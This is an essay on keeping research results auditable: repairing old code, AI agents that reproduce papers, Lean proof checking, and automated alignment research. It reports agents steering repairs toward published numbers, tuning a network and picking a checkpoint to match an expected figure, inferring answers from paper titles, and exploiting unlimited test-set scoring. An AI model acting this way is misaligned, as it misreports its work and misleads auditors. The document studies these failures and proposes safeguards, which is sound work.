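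The auditor also needs to know what the evaluators ran. Three volunteers with 20 days might well score the saved weights and skip the ten-hour training run. That would independently confirm the 37.3%, but not the claim that train.py produced those weights. At EuroSys, the appendix lists the claims the artifact supports, and in 2022 the evaluators also wrote a public summary of their reviews.

An Available badge is good evidence that the files still exist, but the auditor should use a hash or a SWHID to confirm that they are the ones the evaluators saw. Old software is safer to run on an isolated machine, because ageing artifacts can develop security vulnerabilities (*Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science*, 2025).

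Conferences could make badges more informative by archiving the evaluators' logs, output and software versions, which would give a later auditor a successful run to compare with. They could also repeat the test after publication. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* recommends regularly re-examining valuable artifacts, and *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) proposes a standard way for the wider research community to verify published code. Even running the scoring program once a year would show roughly when an artifact broke, so the auditor could search one year of software changes instead of every change since publication.

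## Re-running and repairing old artifacts

Suppose a yearly test shows that the scoring program for the Gemma run has stopped working. Somebody then has to find the cause and, if possible, fix it, but the repair can change the result. A newer library may produce different answers, and a repairer who knows the score should be 37.3% may stop as soon as that number appears. An auditor therefore needs to know both how the repairer got the program running and what it printed.

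### The order of the work

The repairer should check the deposit's hashes, make a copy and leave the original alone. Before making any repairs, they should run the copy exactly as the instructions describe to see whether it still works, and save all the output, even if it is only an error message.

The next step is to identify the kind of failure. The table draws on two studies of old research code, *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues, 2026) and *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (Shulepov, 2026).

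| Failure | Typical sign | First repair to try | How the repair could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A package is missing or incompatible | Installation fails, or the program can't find a module | Install the recorded version from an archive | A newer version may calculate something differently |
| A file is missing | The program looks for a folder on the author's computer | Put the file where the program expects it | The file may be a different version of the data |
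| An outside service refuses access | The program asks for a password or key | Use saved copies of the service's replies | A live service may have changed its content |
| The hardware is unsuitable | The program needs a particular chip or driver | Find a similar machine | Rounding may differ |
| The code has a defect | An undefined variable or a syntax error | Look for an earlier version that ran | Any edit creates a new program |

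The repairer should try to fix the environment before editing the code. If the code is unchanged, the result still comes from the original program, and an auditor who distrusts a replacement package can swap it for another. After an edit, the auditor also has to work out whether the edit changed the experiment. Repairers can avoid many edits, for example by creating the folder the program expects instead of changing the path in the code.

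Each change needs a log entry with the error that prompted it, the old and new versions, and the result. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) describes a recorder that would suit this work. It stores every command with its start and finish times, its error messages and the hashes of the files it produced. It also keeps failed runs and runs that the agent later replaced, of which there were 25 in the study. Setting a time limit in advance also helps, such as the four hours per problem in the ICSE study.

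The last step is to compare the new output with the stored output of the original run, item by item if possible, because two runs can both solve 56 of 150 problems without solving the same 56. If nobody kept the original output, only the published number is left to compare with, which makes a mistaken repair much harder to notice.

### What a limited repair recovers

In August 2026 Shulepov reported on 39 cases from machine-learning research projects. Before running anything, Shulepov chose one version of each project and one command that the project already offered as a test, example or experiment. Only 13 of the 39 commands ran.

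Shulepov then selected 24 of the 26 failures for repair. Repairs could change the environment but not the source code, they could not skip or weaken the chosen command, and the number of attempts was limited. Of the 18 cases that received a serious attempt, 11 ran afterwards, which raised the total that ran to 24 of 39.

Environment repairs alone can therefore get a good share of old projects running again, although the sample is small and not random. The standard for success is also low. In the main batch of 29 cases, 22 of the commands pass if the program finishes, whatever it prints, so the 24 successes don't show that anyone recovered a published result.

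Shulepov warns that a restored environment may differ from the original in ways the project's files don't reveal. The study therefore keeps 13 of 39 as its main record and reports the restored cases separately. An auditor should do the same, because running only after four packages were replaced is a different finding from running without repairs.

The study's main experiment shows how easily such differences escape notice. Shulepov made one deliberate change to each working project, of a kind that a careless repair could also introduce. Each change altered a random seed, allowed a newer version of a package, or altered how the program divided its data for training and testing. One change had no effect because the installer chose the same package version. The projects' own commands detected only two of the other 23, both because a newer package made the command fail. A repairer should therefore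 check seeds, data splits and versions directly against the record of the original run, because a program can finish without an error even when one of them has changed.

Samuel and colleagues wrote a program that repairs the software environments of Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that combine code, its output and explanatory text. They ran it on 443 notebooks from 116 GitHub projects cited in biomedical papers. The program collected the packages each project listed, added any others the code imported, and built a Docker image. It then ran the notebooks and compared the output of each block of code with the output the author had saved.

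The new method fixed installation for 64 (66.7%) of the 96 projects that had failed to install in an earlier study. But only 59 of the 443 notebooks (13%) ran without an error, and only 15 (3%) matched the saved output in every block. PhysiCOOL, one of the projects counted as fixed, installed successfully but then stopped because a module was missing.

A more careful repair could probably do better. An import statement gives a package's name but not its version, so the program often had to guess. It also used Python 3.10 for every project, although some notebooks were written for Python 2.7. The 3% is a poor guide to how many of the original results were wrong, because 114 notebooks used values that change between runs, such as random numbers or the current time.

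### Repairs by AI agents

A coding agent can go further than a fixed procedure because it can read an error message, guess the cause and try again. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 54 papers. The agents received the original code and data, but not the papers, and had to answer 221 questions about the results. Many of the replication packages lacked libraries or pointed to folders on the author's computer.

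Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got all of them working and answered 93.4% of the questions correctly. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1% correctly and produced no answer for 17.8%. Claude Code got every answer right for 78.0% of the papers, compared with 35.8% for Codex.

These results are much better than earlier ones. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) asked agents to rate how reproducible 112 social science papers were, and the best agent was right 36.6% of the time. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published results. The success rate was 94% for teams without AI, 91% for teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant, and 37% for teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT. The teams without AI also found significantly more major coding errors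 than the AI-assisted teams.

Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a likely lower bound on what AI can do alone. The coding agents that Alizadeh and colleagues tested can install and run software themselves, which probably explains part of the improvement. The choice of papers may explain some of it too, because Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that came out identically when people ran the code three times, except for ten deliberately impossible questions. The 93.4% therefore describes artifacts that people could still run, and doesn't show how often an agent can repair one that people have given up on. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) raises a similar objection to CORE-Bench, an older test whose projects all came from a service for sharing ready-to-run code.

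### Writing the program again

If the code is lost or beyond repair, an agent can write a new program from the paper's description. *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, by Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, tested this on 48 economics and political science papers whose results people had already confirmed. One model extracted the methods from each paper without the results. A separate agent received this description, the original data and copies of the results tables with the numbers removed. A program then compared the agent's tables with the published ones.

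The best agent used GPT-5.4 and took about 35 minutes and cost $7.54 per paper, whereas Rougier once spent three months on a single model of the brain. About a third of the cells in the published tables held regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing is associated with another. The agent produced 81% of these coefficients. Of those it produced, 91.2% had the same sign as the original, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% fell within the original's 95% confidence interval, and 43% were within 2% of the published value. Counting the coefficients it failed to produce, the agent got the sign right for about 74% of the full set.

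The largest group of discrepancies came from details that the papers left out or described wrongly. One paper did not say which number stood for Democrats in its data. Claude Code assumed 100. The GPT-5.4 agent correctly assumed 200, and its table came out closer to the original. The two programs would have looked equally reasonable to someone who had only the paper, but one line of the original code would have shown which number was right.

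The same agent can also make different choices from one attempt to the next. Kohler and colleagues had two agents repeat 20 of the papers until each had three attempts. The overall quality of most tables changed little, but about half of the coefficients differed between attempts by more than the original's margin of error. A single reimplementation can support the direction of a finding but is weak evidence about an exact number.

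In a July 2026 study, Hans and Bilionis asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to reimplement each of four papers on scientific machine learning three times. In each run, the agent listed the claims it would try to replicate. They report that it matched all 158 targets across the runs. But the agent had the papers' results, and it chose both the targets and the rules for what counted as a match. It also divided one paper into eight targets in two runs and 25 in the third, so the 158 targets are not distinct claims.

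The researchers also compared 39 of the numerical results with thresholds that the agent had not chosen. Of these, 37 passed, which is a good result and more informative than 158 of 158. The agent had accepted the other two under its own rules. One had an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1%, and the other had an error of 16.4% against a threshold of 10%.

The most recent of these studies, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, August 2026), introduces Replica, a test with 310 tasks from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. The agent receives a paper with one figure removed and has an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate the figure. Many of the original experiments were too large for these limits, so the agent runs a smaller version. A good recreation makes the paper's claim more plausible, but it cannot confirm the published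 numbers.

Falck and colleagues trained a small model, Faraday, to direct GPT-5.5. On tasks from fields outside its training, it scored higher 60% of the time than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone. An AI judge gave the scores. On the tasks used to compare the judge with human experts, its rankings agreed only weakly with theirs, though the experts also agreed little with one another. Every agent scored lower on newer papers, which would make up most of what an auditor of AI-produced research has to check.

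| Study | Models | What the agents received | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *REPRO-Bench*, July 2025 | Older agents | Paper, code and data | The right reproducibility rating |
| Brodeur and colleagues, 2026 | ChatGPT (the abstract gives no version) | Published studies | Reproducing the result |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | Code and data | The right answer to a question about the results |
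| Kohler and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 | Description of the methods, and data | Numbers close to the published ones |
| Hans and Bilionis, July 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Paper, including its results | The agent's own rules |
| Falck and colleagues, August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Faraday, GLM-5.2 | Paper without one figure | An AI judge's score |

Companies have released stronger models since, so these studies probably understate what agents can do now. The studies' success rates are not comparable with one another because the agents started with different materials and had to meet different standards.

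### Whether agents make decay unimportant

The case for spending much on preserving software environments is somewhat weaker if an agent can fix a broken installation in minutes and rewrite a lost program for a few dollars. The agents in these studies repaired many of the faults that stop old code from running, at least in ordinary data analysis. The studies provide less evidence about long training runs on graphics processors, where a full rerun can cost far more than the repair.

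An agent can't recover information that no longer exists anywhere. Hans and Bilionis used one paper that analysed a simulated flow of fluid past a cylinder but didn't include the simulation data. Without that data, the agent could confirm the general form of the equations but not their exact coefficients. Kohler and colleagues gave their agents the original data and skipped papers without usable data.

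Bibal, Minton and colleagues (2025), in *AI Copilots for Reproducibility in Science*, report that an assistant based on GPT-4o cut the time needed to reproduce one paper from 33 hours to about one. This result depended on information missing from the paper and its files. The assistant listed what was missing, and members of the project team, playing the part of the authors, supplied the data, settings and code before the two test users started work. Ten years after publication, there may be nobody who can supply that information.

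A new program also can't show what the old one did. If a rewritten train.py gives Gemma a much lower score, the auditor still needs the original code and trace to find out why. As agents get better at rebuilding software, the original code, data, saved answers and traces become more useful, because a later agent can work from them and the auditor can check the result against them.

### How a repair can destroy the evidence

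If an artifact gives a different result from its paper, the difference may be the most important thing an auditor finds. A repair that aims for the published number can hide that difference. In a hypothetical example from Alizadeh and colleagues, the code produces a statistically insignificant effect of 0.12, but the paper reports a significant effect of 0.18. An agent could leave out some participants or adjust for different variables until it gets 0.18. Each change might look like a reasonable repair, and the final program would appear to confirm the paper.

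Their experiment shows that agents do something similar. Ten of the 221 questions could not be answered because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to say so. Without the paper, both agents did this every time. With the paper, the share of correct responses fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the text. When they were also told to choose the results that most closely matched the paper, the shares were 70.0% and 60.0%.

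Each of these percentages comes from only 30 responses, but for Claude Code, the paper alone did about as much harm as the leading instructions, so neutral wording is not enough protection. Across all 221 questions, however, access to the paper slightly improved both agents' scores, and the leading instructions raised Codex's score from 62.1% to 74.1%. Someone who compared only these overall scores would choose the set-up that was worse at admitting failure.

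An agent can still steer an experiment towards the expected result when the original numbers are hidden. In one Replica task, the agent had to train a network to produce a regular pulse. When the training failed, Codex set the network's starting values to push it towards the right behaviour, then picked a saved version that happened to show the desired result. The original figure was hidden, but the rest of the paper still described what the experiment should show.

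A paper's title and author names may also help an agent find the answers. Claude Code and Codex both answered everything correctly on the social science part of CORE-Bench when they could see this information. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed it, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. The researchers suspect that the agents had used it to retrieve or infer some of the answers.

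### Keeping the repair independent

The simplest safeguard is to give the repair and the comparison to different people or agents. The repairer gets the code, the inputs and the record of the environment. Someone else keeps the paper, the logs and the saved outputs, which may reveal the target result. The repairer can test the program on a few practice problems, then finalize the procedure before the first full run. The person making the comparison should set the tolerance before seeing the new result.

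An agent needs to be kept from seeing the original results, not just told not to look at them. Kohler and colleagues found in early trials that agents often copied the results if they could see them. In the final version, each agent worked in a separate folder and was forbidden to look outside it or search for the paper. The researchers scanned the files and web addresses each agent had opened, checked its programs for hard-coded results, and repeated any run in which information had leaked. An agent repairing old software may need the internet to install packages, but access to package servers alone is usually enough.

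The agent's instructions should state that "this cannot be repaired" is an acceptable answer. A team that uses agents for many repairs could also test them with a few artifacts from which it has removed an essential file. If an agent returns a result for one of these, its other repairs need a closer look.

For an important result, two repairers should work separately and compare their logs only at the end. If their results differ, comparing their recipes shows which choices matter. Agreement is more reassuring, but two copies of the same model may fill a gap with the same wrong guess, so it is better to use different models or a model and a person. The evidence for hiding the target is fairly direct, but none of these studies tested whether a second repair catches mistakes in the first.

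### A repair that changes the score

The example below is invented apart from the original score. In 2030 an auditor wants to check that the trained Gemma model solves 37.3% of the problems. The deposit contains the trained weights, evaluate.py, a container image and the 150 original answers.

| Step | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Run the stored image unchanged | None, because its software doesn't support the available graphics processor |
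| Run the scoring program on the saved answers | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| First repair, with a newer version of the library that generates answers | 33 of 150 (22.0%) |
| Same repair, with the old limit on answer length | 54 of 150 (36.0%) |
| Second repair, with the original software on an older processor | 57 of 150 (38.0%) |

The second step needs no graphics processor, so the auditor can do it before any repairs. It checks whether the paper correctly reported the score of the saved answers.

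The first repairer doesn't know the target and reports 22.0%. The 15-point drop is larger than random sampling would usually cause. The auditor compares the answers problem by problem and finds that 25 changed from pass to fail and two from fail to pass. In 23 of the 25 new failures, the answer breaks off after exactly 256 tokens. The newer library stops there unless the user sets another limit, and evaluate.py doesn't set one. Many of the saved answers are longer, so the original run can't have had this limit. The auditor looks up the old limit in the original library's source code, and the repairer reruns the model with it.

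This correction came after the auditor had seen both scores, so it could be tuning towards the published number. The evidence from the saved answers and the old source code justifies it, and would have justified the same change if it had lowered the score. The second repairer, who knew nothing about the length limit, provides further support. The log should still include the 22.0% and the reason for the correction.

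The auditor can conclude that the stored model still performs about as well as the paper reported under conditions close to the original ones, and that the score depends heavily on a setting that evaluate.py left to the library. The 22.0% is not evidence that the original score was false. None of these steps tested whether train.py produced the weights or whether test problems had leaked into the training data, so the auditor can't conclude anything about either.

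If the saved answers and the old library had both been lost, the auditor would not know which limit the original run had used. The main reason to prefer 36.0% to 22.0% would then be that it is closer to the published score, which is the number being audited. In that case, the auditor should report both scores with the settings that produced them and treat the original claim as unresolved.

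## Keeping machine-checked proofs checkable

A mathematical proof is easier to keep verifiable than a benchmark score. It has no random seed, and an auditor doesn't need a tolerance, because a proof is either valid or it isn't. The number of times a model failed before finding a proof doesn't affect the proof's validity. If the proof is written in a language that a computer can check, the auditor doesn't have to trust the author.

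Until recently, machine-checked proofs took too long to write for most research. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

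In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. According to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with code for Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that checking prevents errors, because the three manuscripts shared one mistake and more than half of all the manuscripts had no Lean code.

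### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is always even. A number is even if it equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*. The author calls the two numbers 2*k* and 2*m* and must show that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), which follows from a law of arithmetic already in Lean's library. If the author had written 2(*k* − *m*) by mistake, the equation would not follow, and Lean would stop with an error.

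Authors rarely write out every step of a Lean proof. They use tactics, small programs that search for the steps and may contain bugs. Lean expands the result into a complete proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against the rules of logic. If a faulty tactic or a dishonest author introduces a bad step, the kernel should reject it.

A proof can also use theorems from a library. The main library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, according to Hales. Lean lets authors leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, or add an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. An auditor therefore has to have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. Most proofs need at most three standard axioms.

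Rechecking a proof is a form of re-execution, but unlike rerunning a training script, it also rules out mistakes in the reasoning, because a correct proof-checking kernel never accepts an invalid step. Strangers can recheck a proof without the author's help. In November 2026 Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and other people checked it with a program that Breitner had only just created, according to his paper *Riemann con leche* (2026).

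### What still breaks

A correct Lean proof stays correct, but checking its code requires a compatible version of Lean. A Lean project normally has one file that names the Lean version and another that names the exact commit of each library. If these files are missing, an auditor will probably try the newest version, which may reject the code.

*The Footprint Moved* reports a small test of whether Lean proofs still compile under newer releases. It comes from Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI agents, which has 26 Lean files supporting its mathematical claims. In November 2026 the agents tested all of them under the Lean releases from 4.31.0 to 4.36.0. One file stopped compiling at 4.33.0 and another at 4.35.0, in both cases because a change to Lean had broken a step in a proof. The agents repaired both files without changing any theorem. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions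 named a Lean version.

Eight theorems in other files still compiled, but Lean 4.36.0 listed an extra axiom for them, the axiom of choice, because it now proved a basic fact about numbers in a different way. The theorems were still true, but the site's claim that they did not use this axiom no longer held.

Two failures in 26 files are too few to estimate a general failure rate. None of the files imported a library, so the rate may well be higher for research proofs that use Mathlib, whose contributors regularly rename theorems and reorganize definitions. The result also can't be applied to Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, two other widely used proof assistants, because they have different libraries and release practices.

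Some proofs are hard to recheck even when their code and software environment haven't changed. When Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena Project, tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He succeeded after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few auditors could do this without help, so the archive should record how much memory and time a successful check took.

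Hosting is the other weak point. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the October deposit as a GitHub repository with rules for revising and citing the papers. OpenAI plans to add more Lean code as it becomes available and is still exploring alternatives hosted by the mathematical community. Until it adopts one, the main copy remains in a repository that its owner can delete.

The repository also changes. When OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts, it revised 14 others, in some cases correcting the statement of a theorem. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of its computer science results, links to the repository's main branch rather than a commit, so a reader in 2030 may find a different theorem from the one someone checked in 2026.

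Losing the Lean code could do more damage here than in ordinary mathematics, where other experts can read the paper. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, call most of the written explanations in the October release impenetrable. They make a similar complaint about OpenAI's earlier solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. There seems to be little doubt that the solution is correct, mainly because of the Lean proof. If nobody could run that proof any more, mathematicians would lose their best reason to believe the result.

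### Old checkers keep old bugs

Running the original version is the safest way to reproduce a result with most software, but it can be a mistake for proofs because the old kernel may have a bug that people have since discovered.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which predicts that a simple procedure for changing a whole number always ends at 1. The proof had no gaps marked `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, but it was wrong. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. This made it possible to prove any statement, including a false one. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

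The false proof also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developer had just fixed. An up-to-date copy would presumably have rejected the proof. An auditor in 2030 who used the July versions of both programs would accept the false proof.

To keep an old proof checkable, researchers can build it with the old version of Lean, export it as a file containing every logical step, and check that file with current kernels. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes a command that exports the proof and checks it with the official kernel and four others. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking method is consistent, so it should never accept a contradiction. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. A second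 version, written in Rust, guards against faults in the software that con-leche runs on.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on computer scientist Lawrence Paulson's blog, argues that storing complete proofs uses a lot of memory for little benefit. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. This is a fair objection to routine double-checking, but it is weaker for archived proofs, because a later auditor has to recheck them anyway and newer checkers will include fixes that the original one lacked.

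According to de Moura, current external checkers can't handle the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. The developers are also working on new export formats and a simpler kernel logic, so an export from 2026 may need conversion before a checker in 2036 can read it. It would be unwise to keep only the export and discard the source code.

### Freezing a proof or maintaining it

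A team can keep a proof checkable by preserving it with the software it needs or by updating it for new versions of that software. The Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection of Isabelle proofs that began in 2004, does both. Its maintainers, who know what has changed in Isabelle, test the entries against new versions and repair those that break, so the work doesn't fall to authors who may no longer be working on their proofs. They also keep older releases of the archive available.

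Lean Pool is a newer, similar effort for Lean proofs that don't fit into Mathlib. It lists 406 projects, with almost 15 million lines in total. People added each project by hand after updating it to the latest versions of Lean and Mathlib, and automatic tests reject any that contain `sorry` or non-standard axioms. The collection has a DOI, but it is too young to show whether volunteers can keep it working for decades.

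Code is harder to maintain if nobody wants it. Avigad and colleagues describe a team that was formalizing a result on packing spheres in eight dimensions when a company, Math, Inc., produced an AI-written version. The team tried to tidy up the generated code, decided that this was more trouble than it was worth, and threw it away. Avigad and colleagues also expect the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value. Mathematicians had few doubts about either theorem, so losing the code would do little harm. The case for maintenance is stronger for a new result that people believe mainly because a computer checked it.

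AI agents could do much of the maintenance, with less risk than when they repair experiments. An agent repairing a proof always knows what result it must reach, but it can't get a bad argument accepted unless it exploits a bug, adds an axiom or changes the theorem, and an auditor can check for each of these. Breitner had not yet seen an agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked to, but Lean's manual recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

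### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement means the same as the one in the paper. Buzzard illustrates this with a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will compile.

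In OpenAI's release, 290 theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, and Buzzard suspects that it published some of the work before the formalization was complete. But a reader who saw only that a paper "has Lean code" could easily assume that its main theorem had been checked.

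The 13% covers only the clearest mismatches. Avigad and colleagues write that many of the release's written and formal versions differ "in subtle or significant ways", though they give no count. The agents at Artificial Wasteland found the same problem on their own site. They corrected 13 descriptions that claimed more than the Lean files proved, although all 26 files had passed every kernel.

Comparing the two statements can take a long time. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated ones. He considers the proof the best evidence that these definitions are right. A wrong definition would often make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but this argument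 can't rule out a mistake that produces a different true theorem.

A tool called comparator helps keep the statement fixed. Somebody writes a challenge file that contains the theorem without a proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that theorem and uses only the permitted axioms. OpenAI's repository includes a folder of challenge files. These files narrow what a person has to read, but somebody still has to compare them with the papers and follow the definitions they use.

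This comparison can become outdated when the code is updated. If a Mathlib definition changes, the same line of Lean may state a slightly different theorem. A maintainer who moves a proof to a new version of Mathlib should recheck the definitions as well as the proof.

### What to archive for a proof

| Item | Why a later auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| All the Lean code, cited by commit and SWHID | One missing file can stop the proof from compiling |
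| The exact versions of Lean and every library, with copies | Newer versions may reject the code or change a definition |
| A challenge file with the final theorem, and a list of the definitions it uses | A person can read these without reading the proof |
| The matching version of the paper, with each theorem linked to its name in Lean | The paper may change later, and the code may cover only part of it |
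| The exported proof and a description of its format | Current kernels can check it without the old software |
| The log of a successful check, with the date, kernel versions, axioms, memory and time | If somebody finds a kernel bug, the log shows which proofs to recheck |
| A signed note from whoever compared the formal theorem with the paper | Kernels can't make this comparison |

The export can be very large, but an auditor can recreate it if the code and the old software survive. The note takes up almost no space, and without it a later auditor may have to reread thousands of lines of definitions.

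## Applying the checks to automated alignment research

Experiments on AI behaviour have no equivalent of Lean's kernel. A claim that a training method makes a model more honest depends on benchmark scores, on models that may be withdrawn, and on how many attempts preceded the reported one. In 2026 Anthropic published two projects in which automated alignment researchers produced many such claims. Both teams took record-keeping seriously, so their projects are a fair test of what an outside auditor could still check in 2031.

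### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The first project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), concerns weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for future AI systems more capable than the people supervising them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open Qwen models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies is better.

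They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached 0.23. They then started nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, each with an isolated workspace and a vague suggestion about where to begin. The agents chose their own experiments, shared findings and code, and sent predictions to a separate server that held the correct answers and returned a score. Within five days, or 800 total hours of work across the agents, they reached 0.97. The computing and model use cost about $18,000.

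The result carried over only partly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened performance on the coding task. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

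The 0.97 is probably also somewhat too high for the original task. The agents could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set. They tried limiting submissions, but only very strict limits, of about ten in hundreds of hours, stopped the agents from exploiting the scores.

### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a wider task, in which agents had to reduce ten known failures in small open models, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). Four agents surveyed the literature, then five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods. Each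 method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. The best method for each failure closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). For deception, the agents proposed 163 methods for Gemma-2-2B, and the best closed 82%. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

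For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, so the researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison. For deception, Anthropic compares six people's ideas, which closed 20% of the gap on average, with the agents' best methods, which averaged 85% over several runs. But Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

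The 82% is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points above the true value, on average. A separate audit with a tool called Petri gave less encouraging results. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents situations that might tempt the model to deceive, talks to it over several turns, and rates its worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained Gemma scored 7.5 and the winning method 5.65, but a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.42. Training did reduce deception, but the winning method was not measurably better than the one from the middle of the leaderboard.

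The check for lost abilities was also weak. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including the one for deception. These methods still passed, because the test had only 200 prompts and a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that abilities are unchanged.

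In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 saved before most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

### What the researchers kept

In April, the agents posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded snapshots of their code. Wen and colleagues stored these outside the agents' workspaces so that no agent could delete them by accident. They point out that agents record every failed idea by default, whereas people usually publish only what worked. They value these logs as training data for later agents and as a way to avoid repeating failures.

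The August rules went further by requiring an agent to write a mini-paper before training anything. The mini-paper described the method, data and settings but contained no results. The system froze the text under a permanent identifier before anyone saw a score, then attached the same text to the result, so the agent could not rewrite its reasoning to fit the outcome. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected it if the two disagreed or if a detail needed to repeat the run was missing. Approval applied only to that exact code, so the agent had to apply again after any edit, and the scoring program rejected anything without approval. Each forum post included a snapshot of the code. These rules guard against the kind of mix-up that Meng and colleagues found in papers by The AI Scientist v2, where a score belonged to a different version of the program.

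Chen, Wen and Kirchner required mini-papers because the agents produce "far more methods than a human could inspect by rerunning them". People's time is more of a limit than computing. Retraining all 1,601 methods at 30 minutes each would take one graphics processor about a month, plus scoring time. Reading all the mini-papers at 20 minutes each would take one person about 13 weeks of full-time work. A later auditor will have to read a sample or leave most of the reading to another agent.

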